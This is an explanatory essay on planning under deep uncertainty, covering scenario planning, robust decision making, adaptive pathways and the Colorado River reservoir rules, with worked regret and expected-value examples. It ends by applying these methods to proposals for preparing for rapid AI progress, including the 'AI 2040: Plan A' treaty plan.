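The scenarios are meant to make managers think through futures they would otherwise dismiss, so none of them has to be an accurate forecast. When oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, Shell reacted quickly because its managers had already considered a collapse. This is a plausible success, but it is a single case from a company known for the method. Companies whose scenarios missed what happened have less reason to publicise them.

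The choice of scenarios is partly arbitrary. People prefer stories about one dramatic event, so they can easily overlook slow changes that add up. Politics can also narrow the range. The UN's climate panel published 40 emissions scenarios that governments had to agree on, and none described a deeply unpleasant future. Outside advice helps, but it may come from people who have read the same stories. When CFG, a European think tank, wrote scenarios about advanced AI, it held feedback sessions with independent experts and consulted the groups behind existing scenarios, including *AI 2027*.

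A set of scenarios can look varied and still leave out a change of pace. For example, a pension planner who tested a reform against all three of the Social Security trustees' cases would not learn how the reform would work if the economy grew by 6% a year.

### Robust decision making

A robust plan is one that does acceptably across many futures, though it may be best in none. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a way to look for such plans with a computer, called robust decision making. The computer simulates a plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, and the planners then work through these steps:

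1. Calculate the plan's regret in each future, which is the gap between its result and the result of the best available plan for that future.
2. Search for the futures in which regret is large, and find out what they have in common.
3. Change the plan to deal with those futures, and test it again.
4. When no further change helps, work out how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be to justify choosing another plan.

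Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simple model of population, economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. Every fixed policy they tried failed in some futures. They did better with an adjustable policy called Safety Valve, which sets emissions targets for the next ten years but relaxes them if meeting them becomes too expensive.

They tested Safety Valve in 2,278 futures, and its regret exceeded 2% in only 51 of them. In those 51, the best policy on average was to enforce strict targets whatever the cost. The strict policy became the better choice overall only if each of the 51 bad futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. The bad futures would then have a combined probability of about 18%, compared with 2% if all the futures were equally likely. People who can't agree on the exact probability of a bad future may still agree that it is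 below 18%.

The result depends on which futures the computer simulates. Lempert and colleagues charted Safety Valve's performance for economic growth of up to 4% a year. They cited the judgement that growth is unlikely to average more than 4% over the century as an example of a sensible limit. They also asked a group of RAND experts to suggest surprises that might defeat the policy, and tested an epidemic, a change in people's values and a technology that cut pollution faster. None of these seriously weakened the policy, but they didn't include a large rise in economic growth. Lempert and colleagues acknowledged that with more time the experts would undoubtedly have found surprises that called the policy into question.

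### Signposts and adaptive pathways

Safety Valve does well partly because it changes when conditions do. To make such a change on time, planners need a signpost, an observable sign, chosen in advance, of which future is arriving. A useful signpost is tied to a specific response. For example, "start building when electricity demand is 26% above today's level" gives a utility a definite point at which to act, which "watch electricity demand" does not.

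The Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues extended this idea into adaptive pathways, a method that fixes in advance when to switch from one action to the next. Planners first estimate the conditions under which each action would stop being good enough. They then map the actions that could replace it and set a trigger for starting work on the replacement, early enough to have it ready by the time the first action fails. Kwakkel and Haasnoot, in *Supporting DMDU*, divide methods for deep uncertainty into shared building blocks so that planners can combine parts of different methods. For example, a utility could use simulations to find when a pathway fails.

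Suppose a utility can supply 1.5 times today's demand, and a new power station takes six years to build. If demand grows by 3% a year, it will rise by 19% during construction. The utility must therefore start building when demand reaches 1.5/1.19, or 1.26 times today's level, which will happen in nearly eight years. If demand grows more slowly, it will reach that level later, and the utility will avoid building too soon.

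### The Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the western United States, has used these methods in preparing rules for operating the Colorado River's reservoirs after 2026. The river basin supplies water to about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland, according to the bureau's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026).

The river's future flow is deeply uncertain. The Bureau of Reclamation explains that rules designed for one assumed future may leave people unprepared if the river turns out drier than expected, or be needlessly expensive or strict if it turns out wetter.

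The Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) therefore describes two tests for each set of rules. A robustness analysis measures how well the rules meet goals, such as protecting water supplies, across a wide range of river flows. A vulnerability analysis identifies the flows under which the rules are likely to fail. For the final version, the modellers simulated each option on 400 sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software they used.

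The results are more useful for comparing options and finding their weak points than for estimating the chance of success. A set of rules that met its goals in 300 of the 400 sequences would not necessarily have a 75% chance of success, because the modellers chose the sequences to cover a broad range of conditions, and some may be much more likely than others.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), a draft published in January, also warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs. A plan built around average flow could easily have missed this. Audubon (2026), a conservation group, and its allies praised the draft for no longer assuming that the river would soon recover, but they are interested parties and were judging only the analysis. It will take years of operation to show how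 well the new rules work.

### Whether the methods improve decisions

No study seems to have measured whether organisations that use these methods get better results than similar organisations that don't. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues) covers theory, applications and what helps or hinders the methods in practice. Applications like these show that organisations can use the methods, but not what would have happened without them.

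It would be hard to arrange a good comparison between extending a trend and looking for a robust plan. Nobody will see how the Colorado River would have fared under rules chosen another way. Researchers could give planners the data that US utilities had in 1970, ask half of them to extend the trend and half to look for a robust plan, and compare the costs under the demand that followed. But many participants would already know that growth had slowed.

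*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the purpose of robust decision making as improving decisions rather than predictions. There is fairly good evidence that the method can find weaknesses in a plan, but the evidence that finding them leads to better outcomes is mostly plausible reasoning and a few success stories.

### One choice worked in full

Suppose a utility can build a large power station now, build one in stages, or wait. Demand may grow slowly, follow its trend or grow fast. The table shows the utility's gain or loss in each case, in millions of dollars.

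| | Slow | Trend | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build large | −40 | 20 | 100 |
| Build in stages | −10 | 15 | 70 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A plan's regret in each column is the best result in that column minus the plan's own result. The best results are 0 if growth is slow, 20 if it follows the trend and 100 if it is fast.

| | Slow | Trend | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build large | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
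| Build in stages | 10 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 90 | 90 |

Building in stages has the smallest maximum regret. It is not the best choice in any of the futures, but its result is always within 30 of the best. This calculation uses no probabilities, so the answer does not depend on how likely each future is.

Expected value does depend on probabilities. Suppose the chances of slow, trend and fast growth are 30%, 50% and 20%:

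- Build large: 0.3 × (−40) + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 18
- Build in stages: 0.3 × (−10) + 0.5 × 15 + 0.2 × 70 = 18.5
- Wait: 0.2 × 10 = 2

Staging is narrowly the best option. If the chances are 20%, 50% and 30% instead, building large is clearly the best, worth 32 compared with 26.5 for staging and 3 for waiting.

If the chance that the trend continues stays at 50%, staging is the best choice when the chance of fast growth is below 20.8%, and building large is best above that. Few forecasters could reliably tell 20% from 22%, but a wrong choice near the threshold costs little on average. At 30% the average cost is 5.5 million dollars, so it would be worth finding out whether the true chance is closer to 20% or 30%.

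### The case for using probabilities anyway

Choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret avoids arguments about probability, but the choice still depends on uncertain payoffs. If building large would earn more than 110 in the fast future instead of 100, staging's largest regret would exceed 40 and building large would become the preferred plan. Nobody can estimate a payoff twenty years away precisely enough to distinguish 100 from 110.

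The rule's choice also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a giant power station that would lose 100 if growth is slow, lose 20 on the trend and earn 160 if growth is fast. Its largest regret is 100, so the rule rejects it. But the best result in the fast future is now 160, which raises the largest regret to 90 for staging and to 60 for building large. The utility therefore switches from staging to building large, even though it rejects the giant station.

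Lempert and colleagues recognise that the rule can give unreasonable results when one extreme but improbable future dominates the calculation. They therefore look for plans with small regret across many futures, and use probabilities at the end to judge the futures that remain.

Hedging also costs money. If demand follows its trend, staging earns 15 instead of 20. A utility that paid a similar price to protect itself against each of droughts, wars, pandemics and new technologies could spend much of its budget on events that never happen. Some people also have good reason to gamble, such as an entrepreneur who cares most about the few futures in which the business succeeds enormously, even if it fails in all the others.

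Defenders of expected value can also point out that a decision still depends on a probability even if the planner refuses to state one. A utility that gives the trend a 50% chance and wants the highest average return should choose staging only if it thinks the chance of fast growth is below 20.8%. Ignoring a well-founded estimate throws away information. Tetlock's nuclear specialists, for example, had estimates worth using even twenty-five years ahead.

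The average return is a weaker guide when all the investments depend on the same event. An investor with a hundred unrelated projects can expect gains on some to cover losses on others. But a change in the pace of growth would affect all of a utility's power stations at once, and probably its interest costs too, so the utility may reasonably accept a lower average return to avoid ruin.

The two approaches are most useful together. Planners can use the probabilities they have good evidence for, then calculate how much the doubtful ones would have to change to alter the decision. In the example, they would only need to agree on whether the probability of fast growth is above or below about one in five.

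### When the warning comes too late

Adaptive plans are weaker when the pace of change rises. Waiting for a signpost works only if it appears early enough to leave time to notice it, agree on what it means and carry out the response.

The utility in the earlier example starts building when demand reaches 1.26 times today's level, because at 3% growth it then has exactly six years before demand exceeds supply. The table shows what happens if the growth rate changes when building starts.

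| Growth in demand after the trigger | Time until demand exceeds supply | Demand when the station opens, relative to existing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 6 years | 100% |
| 6% a year | 3 years | 119% |
| 10% a year | Just under 2 years | 148% |
| 30% a year | 8 months | 404% |

In every row, the utility saw the signpost and acted at once. The signpost still failed in the last three rows because the utility had set the trigger by extrapolating the old growth rate. To be safe at 10% growth, the utility would need 77% spare capacity when it started building, which is more than it has today.

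It could instead shorten its response time by buying the site and obtaining permits in advance. Construction might then take only three years, and the same trigger would be almost exactly right for 6% growth. It could also watch for an earlier sign, such as applications from data-centre developers, although many of those data centres may never be built.

Waiting looked so bad in the regret example because the utility built too late to benefit from the fast future, where it earned only 10. Early warning can make waiting a sensible plan. If the warning came early enough for waiting to earn 90 in that future, its largest regret would fall from 90 to 20, the smallest of the three plans. At the first set of probabilities, waiting would then be worth 18, the same as building large.

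### The case for preparing before an acceleration

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that governments should not wait for certainty about it. To illustrate this pace, the paper imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. President Kennedy had days to consider his response to the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis, but at that speed the whole crisis would last 31 hours.

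They expect people and institutions to speed up much less than technology, and compare the result to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Even in an emergency, official schedules can be slow. In 2020, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The regulator normally has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

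MacAskill and Moorhouse give priority to problems that will arrive before AI can help solve them, and to solutions that take years or will soon become impossible. Countries need time to negotiate treaties, for example, and officials need time to learn about AI. They think some other work can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, they see little point in spending more now on searching for drugs by hand.

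The opportunity for countries to agree to share power, for example, could disappear once it is clear which of them will lead in AI. Before then, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits to a 20% chance of getting everything, but a country that has already won has little reason to share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for proof before preparing to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. The comparison is sound for preparations that take longer than the warning is likely to allow. But insurers can set premiums using records of thousands of earlier fires, and nobody has comparable records for an explosion in AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that much of the preparation costs little if the acceleration never comes, but they don't calculate those costs.

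The value of starting early is the extra loss it prevents compared with waiting for a warning. Suppose a measure costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if progress accelerated. If it works only when started now, it is worth buying when the probability of acceleration is above 2%. If starting after the warning would still prevent $40 million of the loss, acting early saves only $10 million more, and the probability must exceed 10%. This favours early work on treaties, training and emergency powers, and makes equipment that governments could buy quickly later less urgent.

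They also propose agreeing on a trigger in advance, because people may not notice a change that arrives in small steps. Their example is the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. This point might come early enough to be useful, since research could then go at most twice as fast.

It would be hard to tell whether AI has passed this trigger, though. If Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, it already has. But the speed-up of at most 1.2 times in METR's February study would require AI to take over only about a sixth of the work. Governments would need to agree on a measurement and get access to companies' data before they could use this trigger.

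### A plan written for a fast future

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed plan for slowing the acceleration itself. The plan is written as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the project's launch post, the two governments in the story delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI companies publish all their research so that countries can check that others are keeping the agreement and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders.

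Most adaptive plans aim to speed up the response to a warning, but Plan A aims to lengthen the warning period. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Thomas Larsen, Plan A's lead author, wants to spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade instead of a single year. If that worked, legislatures, courts and schools would have about ten times as long to respond to the same technical change.

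The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation and forecasts only what would happen if governments adopted it. It compares Plan A with four other ways the United States might respond. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A*, a post about further research, that describing in detail how a policy would succeed exposes problems that abstract proposals hide. Planners who design a proposal to fit many possible futures may never have to explain how it would work in any of them.

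This is almost the opposite of robust decision making, which tests a plan in thousands of simplified futures. A detailed story can reveal a missing step, such as how inspectors would find a secret data centre, but it gives much less information about how often the plan would fail. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wished Plan A had explained how it should change with the observed rate of progress, and another called it a wish-list that assumes the United States makes only good decisions. Larsen wants more people to write competing scenarios, which would help with the first commenter's complaint if some assumed slower progress.

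In a slow future, where AI cannot speed up its own development, Plan A would be less of a burden than its ambition suggests. Its limit on rapid acceleration would rarely stop anything, although countries would still pay for inspections and companies would lose trade secrets. The burden could be greater if AI improved steadily and safely, because the limit might then delay useful medicines and other products. The case for Plan A therefore depends on how likely a dangerous acceleration is and whether the agreement would hold.

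The plan's timing is already in doubt. In the story, governments adopt it "only in the nick of time". In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) presented in late July, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo expected the decision to come in 2028 or 2029. By November, the AI Futures Project expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. On that forecast, an agreement in 2029 could come two years after the research it is meant to restrain began running without people.

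The first US–Soviet agreement to limit nuclear weapons took about two and a half years to negotiate. If talks on AI began now and took as long, they would end in mid-2029, just when Plan A requires. That would be too late if the November forecast is right, but early enough if Lifland's August forecast, which put the full automation of coding around 2030, was closer. The AI Futures Project said in July that it wanted something like Plan A soon because it didn't know how much time remained. Kokotajlo proposed smaller steps that governments could take first.

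Local planners can't control whether Plan A succeeds, and they would have to account for superintelligence even if it did. A reservoir or railway planned today with a 2046 horizon would still have to operate for six years after superintelligence arrived in 2040. If the agreement failed, superintelligence could arrive before construction had finished.
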